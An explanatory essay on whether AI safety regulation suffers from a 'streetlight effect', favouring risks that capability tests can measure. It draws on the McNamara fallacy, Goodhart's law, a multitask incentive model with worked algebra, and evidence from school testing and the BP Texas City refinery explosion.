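# Regulating what can be measured: the streetlight effect in AI safety governance

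## What is the streetlight effect, and what is the charge against AI regulation?

The streetlight effect is the habit of searching where it is easiest to look rather than where the thing sought is most likely to be. Critics of AI regulation see this effect in the laws and company policies that govern the most capable AI systems. They say the strictest duties cover dangers that engineers can test a model for before release, such as help with making biological weapons or breaking into computer networks, while dangers that nobody knows how to test for get weaker duties or none, even where they may do as much harm. Defenders of the rules answer that a regulator can only enforce what it can check.

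### The drunkard's search

The streetlight effect takes its name from a joke. A policeman sees a drunk man searching for his keys under a streetlight and helps him look. After a few minutes, the policeman asks whether he is sure he lost them here. The man says he lost them in the park, but this is where the light is. The earliest printed version known to O'Toole (*Joke*, 2013) appeared in the Boston Herald of 24 May 1924. In that version, an officer finds a man groping around Copley Square for a two-dollar bill he lost on Atlantic Avenue. In a Persian version of unknown date, the folk figure Nasreddin loses a ring in a dark room and looks for it in the yard.

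Social scientists have used the joke to make a point about method since at least 1964, when the philosopher Abraham Kaplan published *The Conduct of Inquiry*. Kaplan called the error "the principle of the drunkard's search" and thought it spoiled a good deal of work in the behavioural sciences and in the logic that philosophers wrote for them. His complaint grew out of his training under logical positivists, who praised science but spent their effort on specimen sentences such as "all crows are black", which bore little resemblance to scientists' actual work.

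The man in the joke is a fool because he knows that his keys are in the park. Real searchers seldom know that much, so it can be sensible for them to start under the lamp. Suppose the keys are under the lamp with probability 0.2 and in the park with probability 0.8, and that an hour spent searching the right place finds them nine times in ten under the lamp but only one time in ten in the dark park. An hour under the lamp then succeeds with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and an hour in the park with probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The lamp is the better place to start, although the keys are probably in the park. After one fruitless hour there, however, the chance that they are under the lamp drops to about 2 per cent, and an hour in the park becomes more than four times as likely to succeed as another under the lamp. Anyone who accuses a searcher of the streetlight effect therefore needs a view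 of where the keys are likely to be and how hard they are to find in the dark, as well as where the searcher is looking.

### The McNamara fallacy and the body count

A related error is named after Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968. The American pollster Daniel Yankelovich described it in four steps. People first measure whatever is easy to measure, which he did not object to. They then leave out what is hard to measure, or put an arbitrary number on it. Next they assume that whatever they left out cannot matter much, and finally they deny that it exists.

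This passage predates *Corporate Priorities*, the 1972 publication to which writers often credit it, as Stavrow does in *The McNamara Fallacy*. Today in Science History's *Daniel Yankelovich Quotes* takes the wording from the magazine *Sales Management* of 15 November 1971, and Yankelovich coined the phrase in a speech to the Sales Executives Club of New York on 15 October that year. An archive entry for *The Meaning of Marketing* (Zornow, 1971), another address to the club that day, supports the October date.

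The streetlight effect requires only the first two of Yankelovich's steps. An official can leave a danger out of the tests because no method exists to test for it, and still believe that it is serious. An official who takes the lack of a measurement as a reason to believe the danger is minor commits the McNamara fallacy.

Yankelovich thought that this habit had led the United States to defeat in Vietnam. By one account, the Air Force general Edward Lansdale told McNamara in early 1962 that his list of measures for the war lacked an "x-factor", the feelings of ordinary rural Vietnamese. McNamara pencilled it in, then erased it with a sarcastic remark about measuring it. The body count, the number of enemy dead that units reported after an action, became notorious. General William Westmoreland, the American commander, hoped to reach a "crossover point" at which the enemy would lose more soldiers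 than it could replace. His staff needed a figure for enemy losses to know how near that point was.

*The War in Numbers* (2024), a chapter in a Cambridge history of the war, describes how the figures were produced. Headquarters pressed unit commanders for high counts, and officers who didn't deliver them risked their promotions. Many counted dead civilians as soldiers or simply made up a number. Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded a battalion in Vietnam and later led US forces against Iraq in 1991, recalled answering "250" so that his callers would leave him alone. Another example in the chapter is closer to Kaplan's drunkard. In 1964, American advisers began to judge South Vietnam's coastal patrols by the number of fishing boats they searched each month. According to a Vietnamese officer who commanded the patrols, the crews then went where there were the most fishing boats instead of where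 they were more likely to find the enemy.

McNamara never accepted that counting had been the mistake. In his 1995 memoir, *In Retrospect*, written with VanDeMark, he grants that nobody can quantify honour or beauty, but insists that "things you can count, you ought to count", including loss of life in a war of attrition. He admits that the reports often misled him.

The familiar story may be too simple. Askonas (2017), in *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V*, a criticism of a television documentary on the war, points out that headquarters took in more than 180 measures, and puts the error in its totals of enemy dead at no more than fifteen or twenty per cent. *The War in Numbers* likewise allows that the totals may not have been too high, since the invented bodies were offset by the many dead whom Americans had no chance to count. Askonas argues that the command instead misjudged how many deaths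 North Vietnam would tolerate and how far its forces could limit their losses by declining to fight. A body count could not measure either. The generals had a fairly good number for enemy deaths but only poor guesses about these two things, which is closer to Yankelovich's point than the lying is. The 180 measures are a separate warning, because collecting more numbers did not improve those guesses.

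### Goodhart's law is a different problem

The lying is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, which says that a measure stops being useful once people are rewarded for its level. Askonas argues that the body count would have stayed useful if headquarters could have gathered it in secret, but superiors judged field officers by the figures those officers supplied. Most officers held a field command for six or twelve months, far too short for rural construction or political work to show results, but they could raise their body counts within weeks by pursuing the enemy more aggressively. During one operation the 9th Division reported 10,899 enemy dead but only 748 captured weapons, which raises doubts about whether all the dead were enemy fighters.

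Volkswagen is the best-known industrial case. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the company had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on while the test ran. On the road, the same cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to forty times the permitted level. The regulator was measuring the right thing, because nitrogen oxides harm people, but Volkswagen corrupted the result.

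In a streetlight case, nobody measures the thing at all, so there is no result to corrupt. A regulator can counter cheating by varying the test, keeping its details secret or measuring cars' emissions on the road with a portable instrument. None of this helps with a pollutant that the law doesn't limit and the laboratory has no instrument to measure. The body count suffered from both problems, which is one reason people so often confuse them.

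### How a test score sets off a duty

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its developer cannot tell from the design everything the model will be able to do, so before release the developer's staff, and sometimes outsiders, run capability evaluations. These test what the model can do and usually produce a score on a set of tasks. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which extra safeguards or duties begin.

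A hypothetical company tests its models with 100 questions about what goes wrong when someone tries to grow a dangerous virus in a laboratory, and its policy sets the threshold at 80 correct answers. This year's model gets 62, so the company releases it as usual. Next year's model gets 84, so the policy requires the company to block requests for help with such work and protect the model's files from theft before releasing it. Real policies leave more room for judgement, but many share this form, known in the field as an "if-then commitment". Painter, in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, stresses the value of such policies as a roadmap for keeping a firm's safety and security in step with its technology. He is the policy director of METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that develops tests for dangerous capabilities.

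The score of 84 is meaningful only if the questions fairly represent the real work and the testers drew out the model's best performance. Someone must also have thought of the danger beforehand, because a danger that nobody wrote a test for can never cross a threshold. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) assigns evaluations a crucial role in safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. But it describes the fundamental limitations of evaluations as unsolved.

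The thresholds themselves have drawn criticism. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024) examined the AI Safety Levels, a graded scale in the first version of the safety policy of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. It found no rigorous justification for the quantities the scale used to define a catastrophe. These quantities are an example of the arbitrary numbers Yankelovich described, even though they concern a risk that the company did try to measure.

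### Three places where the effect can occur

The streetlight effect can distort the choice of which risks get rules at all, and the charge against AI regulation is mainly about this choice. A developer can test whether a model knows how to grow a virus, but it has no comparable test for harm that builds up from many models working at once, or from a single model embedded in a larger social system. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* lists both as events that Anthropic's scale overlooked.

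The streetlight effect can also distort the choice among tests for a single risk. *The Streetlight Effect in AI Safety Assessments*, a talk by a doctoral researcher in the philosophy of AI, examines the common practice of giving a chat model a questionnaire about its values or about what it would do in an imagined situation. Questionnaires are quick and inexpensive, but the greater danger comes from agents, which are systems built on such a model that can take actions such as running programs or sending messages. An agent's inputs and available actions differ from those of a chat model answering a questionnaire, its environment responds to what it does, and the processing inside the model probably differs too. The talk concludes that the answers are unlikely to represent what the agent would do. The method also assumes that a model can report accurately on its own behaviour in situations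 it has never met, and tends to do so. If that assumption fails, the questionnaire lacks construct validity, meaning that it does not measure what it is supposed to measure. Many tests may therefore exist for a risk that remains mostly unmeasured.

Finally, governments choose where to intervene. Someone who wants to make a virus with a model's help still needs materials, and companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders. A government worried about biological weapons can therefore regulate the model, the DNA suppliers or both. The model is more convenient to regulate because a few developers control it and can repeat the same test as often as they like, but that convenience doesn't determine where a safeguard would prevent the most harm.

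### The charge as an argument

Critics tend to make the charge in a sentence or as a metaphor. Set out in full, it has four premises:

1. The strongest duties attach to risks that have model-level tests, meaning tests run on the model itself, apart from the people, firms and institutions that will use it.
2. Testability, not gravity, selected those risks.
3. Some risks without such tests are at least as grave.
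4. Duties on the tested risks draw effort away from the others, or leave them without any.

Anyone can check whether duties follow tests by reading the laws and policies. It is harder to show that risks were chosen because they could be tested, even though OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, lists "measurable" among its criteria for the risks it tracks. Duties and tests would also match if officials had picked the gravest dangers first and then paid scientists to build tests for them. The charge of a streetlight effect requires that risks were chosen for their testability. Otherwise, the rules might still be lopsided, but through ordinary misjudgement.

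A critic who says AI regulation suffers from the streetlight effect has to argue that a risk nobody has measured is as large as one that somebody has, which is hard to show. The criticism depends on this comparison, because if the tested risks are also the worst ones, there is little wrong with regulators focusing on them.

The last premise combines two claims that call for different remedies. The first is that stronger duties on measured risks displace effort from unmeasured ones, as when a company moves researchers off an open question about society to staff its virus tests. If this displacement is common, every new duty on a tested risk has a hidden drawback. The second is that nobody was working on the untested risk to begin with, and the rules do nothing to change that. In that case, the existing duties are harmless in themselves, and the critic's objection is that legislators have not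 written rules for the untested risk.

The main reply is that regulators cannot enforce a duty that nobody can measure. An inspector could not find a breach, and a firm could claim to comply whatever it did. *building technology to drive ai governance*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, supports this with examples from other fields where an instrument made a rule workable. Fuel-economy standards for cars rely on the chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers on which a laboratory can repeat the same drive, and emissions trading relies on devices that continuously monitor a plant's emissions. (Volkswagen used software to cheat in tests on rollers of this kind, so a rule with a good instrument is still subject to Goodhart's law.) Noam Chomsky once told the drunkard's story to make a similar point, that science also looks where the light is because it "has no other choice". The essay's examples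 suggest that regulators have more choice than that, because people had to build those instruments. It lists tests for deception and a way of accounting for computing power among the instruments that AI governance still needs.

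## Why would measuring one risk reduce effort on another?

A company has a limited number of safety researchers, so a rule that rewards part of their work gives managers a reason to move people to that part. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows when such a move does more harm than good. The paper opens with a debate over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills being tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests did not cover.

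In their model, an employer wants several things from a worker, who finds effort burdensome and decides how much to put into each. The employer sees only imperfect signals of the results, and for some tasks sees nothing, so it pays a fixed wage plus a bonus based on what it can see. In earlier models with a single task, a bigger bonus led to more work, and the main argument against it was that a worker paid by an imperfect measure can lose money through bad luck. With two tasks, a bonus for one also draws the worker's attention away from the other.

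In the model's most extreme result, a homeowner hires a builder to renovate her house. She can measure whether he finishes on time but not whether he is careful, and a careless job is worthless to her however quickly he finishes. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the builder enjoys a certain amount of work for its own sake and doesn't mind how he divides it between speed and care, so on a fixed wage he divides it as she asks. If she adds any bonus for punctuality, he puts all his attention into punctuality and she gets nothing of value. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even though she could measure punctuality and he would respond to the money.

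This result depends on the builder treating an hour of care and an hour of speed as perfect substitutes. Most pairs of tasks compete less directly, and in a few pairs, work on one task helps with the other.

### A worked illustration

The following illustration is much simpler than the model in the paper. A developer chooses an amount of effort e1 on a tested risk and e2 on an untested one. Each unit of effort brings it a reward, b1 for the tested risk and b2 for the untested. The first reward might be permission to release a model or the avoidance of a fine. The second cannot come from a score, but it need not be zero: employees may care about the untested risk, and the company may fear lawsuits or a scandal. The developer's cost is

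(e1² + e2²)/2 + g·e1·e2

The squared terms mean that each further unit of work on a risk costs more than the last. The number g, which lies between −1 and 1, says how much work on one risk raises the cost of work on the other. It is positive if both need the same scarce researchers. The developer adds effort on each risk until the last unit costs as much as it brings in:

b1 = e1 + g·e2

b2 = e2 + g·e1

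Solving these two equations gives

e1 = (b1 − g·b2)/(1 − g²)

e2 = (b2 − g·b1)/(1 − g²)

Suppose g is 0.5 and both rewards are 1. The developer then puts 0.67 units of effort into each risk. A new law raises the reward for work on the tested risk to 1.5 and leaves the other reward unchanged. Effort on the tested risk doubles to 1.33, and effort on the untested risk halves to 0.33. Total effort rises from 1.33 to 1.67, so the developer could truthfully say that it was doing more safety work than before. If the law raised the reward for work on the tested risk to 2, work on the untested risk would stop.

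The law has added 0.67 units of tested work and displaced 0.33 units of untested work. It does harm if a unit of untested work is worth more than 1/g times as much as a unit of tested work, which here means more than twice as much. Displacement alone therefore doesn't prove harm. If g were only 0.1, the untested work would have to be worth more than ten times as much for the law to do harm.

"Worth" here means the harm that an additional unit of effort would prevent, not the size of the danger. Another researcher may prevent little harm by working on an enormous danger that nobody knows how to reduce.

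The threshold of two also leaves out the developer's own costs, which rise by 0.5 in this example. Subtracting these costs from the total, as Holmstrom and Milgrom do, makes harm more likely. If a unit of tested work is worth 3, for instance, the law does harm once a unit of untested work is worth more than 4.5, or one and a half times as much.

A legal duty often demands a fixed amount of work instead of paying for each unit. The developer's second condition covers this case because it can be rewritten as e2 = b2 − g·e1. If the law requires 1.33 units of tested work, the developer again does 0.33 units of untested work. Unlike a reward, a fixed duty gives the developer no reason to move more people to tested work once it has done what the law requires. If the developer was already doing that much, the duty does not reduce untested work.

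### A better test does not cure displacement

It would be natural to blame the trouble on poor tests. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an exact measure of one task can leave the problem in place. For a teacher whose measured work carries no error, the best bonus in their model is

B1 − B2·C12/C22

where B1 and B2 are the values of a further unit of measured and unmeasured work. C12 is the amount by which work on one task raises the cost of another unit of the other, and C22 is the rate at which the cost of unmeasured work rises as the teacher does more of it. With the developer's cost function, C12 is g and C22 is 1, so the best reward becomes B1 − g·B2. It falls to zero when untested work is worth 1/g times as much as tested work. Beyond that point, a regulator would do better to offer no reward for the tested work at all, however accurate the test. (This assumes that the developer's work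 on the untested risk comes from its own convictions, as Holmstrom and Milgrom assume of teachers and higher-order thinking.)

Everything turns on g, and nothing in the algebra requires it to be positive. Here is the same change in the law at three values of g, with the reward for untested work held at 1:

| g | Tested and untested effort when b1 = 1 | Tested and untested effort when b1 = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
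| 0.5 | 0.67 and 0.67 | 1.33 and 0.33 |
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 1.5 and 1 |
| −0.5 | 2 and 2 | 2.67 and 2.33 |

At zero, the law has no effect on untested work. This might happen if a company hires outside biologists to run its virus tests while its own researchers carry on as before. At −0.5, the law increases both kinds of work. Suppose a company must watch for customers who seek help with a biological weapon, and builds a system that flags unusual patterns in their conversations. It can then use the same system, at little extra cost, to look for customers who have become dependent on the model, which no law requires. In this case, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula gives a stronger reward for the tested task than the task would merit on its own, because part of the benefit comes from the additional untested work.

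A company can also change g through how it organises work. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should give the tasks easiest to monitor to one worker and the hardest to another. It can then reward the first worker strongly without tempting the second to neglect the hard-to-monitor tasks. In an AI company, this would mean a separate team for untested risks, with a budget that managers could not divert when a test was due. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that separation has limits, because a factory worker paid by the piece can always work faster by taking less care, and no employer can assign that care to someone else. Two safety teams may also still compete for computing power or for the attention of the same executives.

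As evidence for the model, Holmstrom and Milgrom cite earlier studies of electronics companies. These companies tended to employ their own sales staff, instead of using independent agents, when it was hard to measure what each person had sold. This fits the model, since an agent paid by commission might neglect customers' long-term goodwill. The evidence is indirect, though, because it concerns the contracts that companies chose and does not track anyone moving effort from an unmeasured task to a measured one.

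### When data makes searchers miss something better

Measurement can attract people to a topic even when nobody rewards them for choosing it. A researcher who knows roughly what one line of work will yield may prefer it to one nobody knows anything about. Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024) studied this effect in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, using a model, a laboratory experiment and forty years of genetic research. The working paper, revised in June 2025, has not been peer reviewed.

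In the model, several people choose among projects of unknown value, then choose again after everyone has seen what the first choices yielded. Any number of them can pick the same project and each receive its full value. In one of the paper's examples, five people face five projects, each with a 70 per cent chance of being worth nothing, a 10 per cent chance of being worth 6 and a 20 per cent chance of being worth 15. If everybody learns at the start that one project is worth 6, anyone who picks it twice earns 12. Anyone who explores alone can expect 3.6 in the first round and 7.8 in the second, since they can return to the known project if they find nothing better. This total of 11.4 is less than 12, so everybody stays with the known project and nobody finds one worth 15.

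With no information, the five would have spread out over all five projects. They would have found one worth 15 about two times in three, and each could have expected roughly 14.6. Accurate information has made all of them poorer, even though each has acted rationally in ignoring the benefit his search would have brought to the other four.

The trap arises only when the known project is good enough to tempt people but not one of the best. If it is worthless, information about it does little damage, because people avoid it and explore the rest. If it is one of the best, people are right to crowd onto it. The best projects must also be neither so rare that searching for them is wasteful nor so common that people search anyway.

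Hoelzemann and colleagues tested these predictions in December 2024 on 180 people recruited through a laboratory in Vienna. Groups of five searched for gems in five mountains on a screen. Each mountain had a 60 per cent chance of hiding a topaz, a 20 per cent chance of hiding a ruby and a 20 per cent chance of hiding a diamond. Diamonds were always worth the most. In some rounds, the screen showed from the start what one mountain held.

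When the players saw nothing in advance, they found a diamond in every round that contained one. When they saw where a ruby was, they found the diamond in only 46 per cent of such rounds. They also explored fewer of the hidden mountains (45 per cent instead of 83 per cent) and earned less (68 per cent of the maximum instead of 73 per cent). Earnings fell only modestly because the ruby paid well at once, so groups earned more in the first half of the round and less in the second. Seeing a topaz made no clear difference to any of these results.

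The paper's evidence from outside the laboratory comes from the search for genes that cause disease. By 1982, researchers had identified a moderately promising gene for Tangier disease, a rare condition that leaves people with very little HDL cholesterol. They kept working on that gene and did not find the true cause, a different gene, until 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, which affects the colon, found only weak candidates. Researchers searched more widely and found its cause in 1991, although the two diseases had attracted a similar number of publications.

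Hoelzemann and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in thousands of diseases, using a database that scores the evidence linking each gene to each disease. They called a gene weak if its score was in the bottom 60 per cent, middling if it was in the next 30 and a breakthrough if it was in the top 10. Among diseases with no breakthrough by 2000, they compared those whose best gene was middling with those that had only weak ones. The diseases with a middling gene were 10.5 percentage points less likely to have a breakthrough and took 1.7 years longer to reach one. These figures come from the paper's results table, which covers 4,760 diseases. The paper's abstract and introduction give larger figures, 16 points and 2.8 years, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

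Some of these diseases may have no better gene to find, a possibility the paper addresses with two checks. The first uses geneticists' tendency to study human genes that have a counterpart in mice, because experiments on them are cheaper. Whether those genes turn out to be middling for a given disease is close to chance, and breakthroughs were again rarer and later for diseases where more of them were middling. The second check keeps only the diseases for which researchers had found a strong gene by 2019, and the delay remained. Researchers looked at fewer new genes in the years just after a middling discovery, though not over the period as a whole.

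Competition weakened the effect in both settings. Seeing a ruby discouraged exploration less when only the first three players to choose a mountain could profit from it, and had no effect when only one could. Among the diseases with the fewest research teams, finding a middling gene early lowered the chance of a breakthrough by 16.5 percentage points. Among those with the most teams, the difference was small and could have been due to chance.

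Safety research resembles the diamond game in that people share what they find. A company that develops a test for a neglected risk pays for the attempt, and its rivals can use the method once it is public. Established work on virus tests, which reliably produces results of some value, could then be the equivalent of the ruby. Competition helps in the game when players compete for the reward for the discovery itself. AI companies compete fiercely, but for customers, and a company may not gain any by finding a new way to test for a risk that customers cannot see.

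### Why distrusted officials prefer numbers

In the worked illustration, somebody has already decided to reward tested work more than untested work. The historian of science Theodore Porter offers an explanation for such decisions in *Trust in Numbers* (1995). He thinks officials and professionals turn to numbers more often because outsiders distrust their judgement than for the reasons commonly supposed, which are that their field is maturing or wants to be like physics. In *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996), Porter describes quantification as a "technology of distance". People who know one another well can settle a question through shared experience and tacit skill, but strangers want a rule that gives the same answer whoever applies it.

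His main example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and waterways. A 1936 law barred it from building a flood-control project unless the benefits exceeded the costs. This changed little at first, because the members of Congress who oversaw the Corps wanted projects for their own districts and did not check its calculations closely. But electricity companies opposed public dams and railways opposed canals, and both sent people to hearings to ask how the Corps had estimated future freight or chosen its interest rate.

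Other government agencies caused the Corps even more trouble. Both the Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams, wanted to dam the Kings River in California. Under a presidential directive, the choice was to depend on whether irrigation or flood control brought the greater benefit. The two agencies calculated the benefits by different methods and got contradictory answers, and the dispute lasted more than a decade. To avoid another, the government moved towards uniform methods and brought in economists to apply them. The engineers accepted formulas because they could no longer defend their own discretion, not because they had found that formulas picked better dams.

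Professions with a higher standing could refuse to replace their judgment with uniform rules. Surfing Complexity's *Book review trust in numbers* (2024) describes how a parliamentary committee in nineteenth-century Britain asked actuaries for a procedure for identifying unsound insurance companies. Actuaries from the reputable firms replied that soundness was a matter of "judgment and discretion", and warned that uniform rules might produce uniform errors. Their answer also suited them, since it left outsiders no way to check their work.

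American accountants made a similar case in the 1920s and 1930s, arguing that figures mislead without an expert to interpret them, and largely lost. Porter adds that an auditor might not want to give an opinion anyway, because investors can sue him if he declares a company healthy and it fails. A number obtained by the approved method is easier to defend.

An official who tells an AI company to do more about a risk that has no test is in the same position as the engineers. The company can call the demand arbitrary, and a rival can complain that the company was treated more leniently. An official who points to a score avoids both complaints. If Porter is right, officials should prefer testable duties most strongly where companies, courts and the public trust the regulator least. They can have this preference without committing the McNamara fallacy, since they may avoid an untested risk only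 because they could not justify their decisions about it.

Porter thinks rules can promote fairness as well as give the weak a refuge. He told Florin, in *The Greatest Number*, that rule-bound rigour "enforces a kind of equality". A few welfare officers relying on their own sense of who was in need might favour people near to them, and anyone they saw as different would suffer. He would let discretion soften the rules without replacing them. But he also observes that some disciplines narrowed their subject matter to suit their statistics, which is the problem that critics of AI regulation have in mind. His evidence, which consists of case histories, makes it plausible that distrust produces a preference for numbers. It cannot show how often this happens, or how much of the preference arises because numbers work better, as they may have done in drug trials.

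### How to find the sign of g

An investigator could measure displacement by comparing changes in effort. If a law changes only the reward for tested work, the change in untested effort divided by the change in tested effort equals −g. In the example above, untested effort fell by 0.33 and tested effort rose by 0.67, so g is 0.5. The investigator would not have to measure the untested risk, because a company's payroll and records of computer use can show how much work it puts into a problem even if nobody can tell how much good the work does.

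The investigator would need those records, sorted by risk, from before and after a duty on a tested risk became stricter. They would also need the same records from a similar company to which the stricter duty did not apply, because a public scandal or a new source of money might increase every kind of safety work at once and hide a positive g. It would help to follow both companies for a year or more. In the weeks before a release, a company can only reassign its existing staff, but later it can hire, so g may be positive at first and close to zero afterwards.

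If g were negative, the records would show staff working on the untested risk with tools or data that the company had built for the tested one, and that work would grow after the duty took effect. If the records showed that nobody had worked on the untested risk even before the law changed, the duty could not have displaced any work on it. The critic would then have to rely on the other half of the fourth premise, that the rules leave such risks without any duty. Published research is a poor substitute for the records, because a company chooses what to publish and may keep its tests for dangerous abilities private.

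Holmstrom and Milgrom supported their model with evidence about sales staff and restaurant managers, Hoelzemann and colleagues observed geneticists and players in a game, and Porter wrote about engineers who built dams. Their findings are good reasons to look for displacement in AI companies, but they don't provide an estimate of g there or establish whether it is positive or negative.

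## What happened when other fields were governed by indicators?

No one has yet compared staffing records from AI companies, so the nearest evidence on displacement comes from older fields. Governments and companies have used indicators to run schools, refineries and hospitals for decades, and researchers and accident investigators have studied what happened to the things those indicators left out. Defenders of targets find their best evidence in English hospitals, and critics find theirs at a BP refinery in Texas.

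### Teaching time in American schools

In 1996, Chicago's public school system began holding back pupils in three grades who scored too low in reading and mathematics, and putting schools on probation if too few of their pupils read at the national norm. *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (Jacob, 2005) found that scores in both subjects rose sharply compared with the city's earlier trend and with other large Midwestern cities. But younger pupils did no better on a state exam that carried no consequences. Jacob's analysis of individual questions suggested that pupils had learned skills specific to the high-stakes test and had tried harder on it. Teachers also shifted effort away from the low-stakes subjects of science and social studies, placed more pupils in special education, and held some back before the rules required it.

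Jacob and Levitt estimate that teachers or administrators cheated on tests in at least 4 to 5 per cent of Chicago's elementary classrooms each year, and that small changes in incentives strongly affected how often they did so. This cheating corrupted the measure itself, as Volkswagen's did, whereas losing science lessons to tested subjects is an example of displacement.

The federal No Child Left Behind Act, which took effect in 2002, put schools across the country under similar pressure. It required states to punish schools whose pass rates fell short, and the tests that counted were in reading and mathematics. The Center on Education Policy's *Instructional Time in Elementary Schools* (2008) reports a nationally representative survey of 349 school districts on how their elementary school week had changed between 2001–02 and 2006–07.

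| Subject or period | Share of all districts that changed it | Average change in those districts (minutes a week) |
|---|---|---|
| English language arts | 58% added time | +141 |
| Mathematics | 45% added time | +89 |
| Social studies | 36% cut time | −76 |
| Science | 28% cut time | −75 |
| Recess | 20% cut time | −50 |
| Art and music | 16% cut time | −57 |
| Physical education | 9% cut time | −40 |

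Altogether, 62 per cent of districts added time for English or mathematics, by an average of 186 minutes a week. Most of them, 44 per cent of all districts, also cut time from other subjects or breaks, by an average of 145 minutes a week, or about a third of the time these had before. Averaged over all districts, schools added roughly 115 minutes and cut 64. A little over half of the added time therefore came from subjects and breaks on the survey's list, and the rest must have come from longer days or from time that the survey did not cover. If the law had caused the whole change, g, the number that sets how strongly two kinds of work compete in the worked illustration, would be about 0.55.

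That is a large assumption, because the survey had no comparison group and relied on what district officials reported. The US Education Department also disputed the general picture. When Education Week (2007) asked for its evidence, the department's press secretary replied that a quarter of elementary schools had lengthened their teaching time between 2003–04 and 2004–05, while 2 per cent or fewer had cut art, music or physical education by half an hour or more. These figures conflict with the survey less than they seem to, because they cover one year instead of five and count cuts in subjects that few districts in the survey had cut either. The trend may also be older than the law, which is a better reason for caution. According to NCES (2007), the department's statistics agency, teachers of grades 1 to 4 spent 11.6 hours a week on English in 2003–04, up from a low of 10.5 hours in 1990–91.

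Dee and Jacob (2010) dealt with this problem by comparing states that already punished schools for poor scores with states where the federal law introduced the practice. They still found that teachers had moved time from social studies and science to the tested subjects. Younger pupils improved in mathematics, but there was no sign that anyone read better, even though reading had gained the most time. Teachers also reported that pupils had better attendance, punctuality and intellectual interest, which the tests did not measure.

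The untested subjects did not clearly suffer either. *Under Pressure*, by Reback, Rockoff and Schwartz, compared very similar schools that faced different risks of failure because their states had set different rules. Pressure shifted time towards specialist teachers in the high-stakes subjects. Yet its effects on achievement in science, reading and mathematics, and on how much pupils enjoyed learning, were positive or neutral. Perhaps pupils who get more help with reading can learn more from a science book, or perhaps the lost science lessons had taught them little. However, social studies lost more time than science, and the study did not report on it.

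The comparison with AI companies holds best in the weeks before a release, when they have no time to hire more staff. Pupils sat science exams even though these carried no penalties, so researchers could check whether pupils were learning less science. If an AI company neglects a risk that has no test, researchers have no such results to check, and this difference favours the critics.

### Injury rates at the Texas City refinery

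On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a processing unit when liquid hydrocarbons flooded its distillation tower. Pressure forced the liquid out of a vent stack. The explosions that followed killed 15 workers and injured 180 others, many of them in or around work trailers near the stack, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP America (Texas City) Refinery Explosion*. The board is a federal agency that investigates major chemical accidents.

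BP had judged the safety of its refineries largely by personal injuries, such as those from slips, trips and falls, and its injury rate had been improving. It gave much less attention to process safety, which means keeping flammable and toxic materials inside their equipment. At the board's urging, BP set up and funded an outside panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), or Baker Panel, reviewed all five of the company's US refineries. It accepted that personal safety had improved significantly, but concluded that BP had mistaken lower injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety, and that this had "created a false sense of confidence" (quoted on the blog Spewing Forth, 2007).

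An accurate injury rate can be almost useless for judging the risk of an explosion, because slips on wet floors have different causes from a tower flooding when a gauge misreads the level or an alarm fails. According to ISHN's *Report details safety shortcomings at BP refineries*, the panel's report described unaddressed thinning of pipes, overdue and badly conducted equipment tests, and a failure to learn from near misses at all five refineries. These problems would not raise the injury rate until something burst.

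The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety law, also relied on injury rates, sending its inspectors mainly to sites where they were high. Don Holmstrom, who supervised the Chemical Safety Board's investigation, said that this had reduced attention to rarer but catastrophic accidents. Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* quotes him as saying that OSHA had made only one planned process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998, although the refinery had a history of fatal accidents going back to 1985. He also thought that OSHA had too few qualified inspectors, so choosing sites better would not have been enough.

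The evidence for displacement is weaker at Texas City, although the case is often told that way. The Baker Panel documented that managers had a good number for one kind of safety and assumed the other kind was fine, which is closer to the McNamara fallacy. Holmstrom's remark about the inspectors suggests displacement, but nobody measured how BP's effort on process safety changed as its work on injuries grew. The company might have neglected its pipes even if it had never counted falls. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) also blamed cost-cutting and production pressure, either of which could have done the damage alone. Investigators also came to Texas City because it had exploded, and other refineries may have watched their injury rates just as closely while still looking after their equipment.

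The board still wanted companies to measure safety. It asked BP's executives to adopt new indicators and a better system for reporting incidents, and it asked the American Petroleum Institute (the industry's trade body) and the steelworkers' union to develop process safety indicators for the whole industry. In 2010 the institute published a standard that arranges these indicators in four tiers. The first tier counts the most serious leaks and other unplanned releases, and the second counts smaller ones. The third covers occasions when a safety system had to act or a process went outside its safe limits. The fourth covers the upkeep of the safeguards, such as whether staff have finished inspections on time.

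Companies can report the first two tiers publicly because a leak of a given size means much the same at any refinery. The lower tiers should give earlier warning, but each site chooses and defines them to suit its own equipment, so outsiders cannot easily use them to rank refineries. The industry therefore has its own streetlight effect, because the easiest numbers to compare measure leaks that have already happened.

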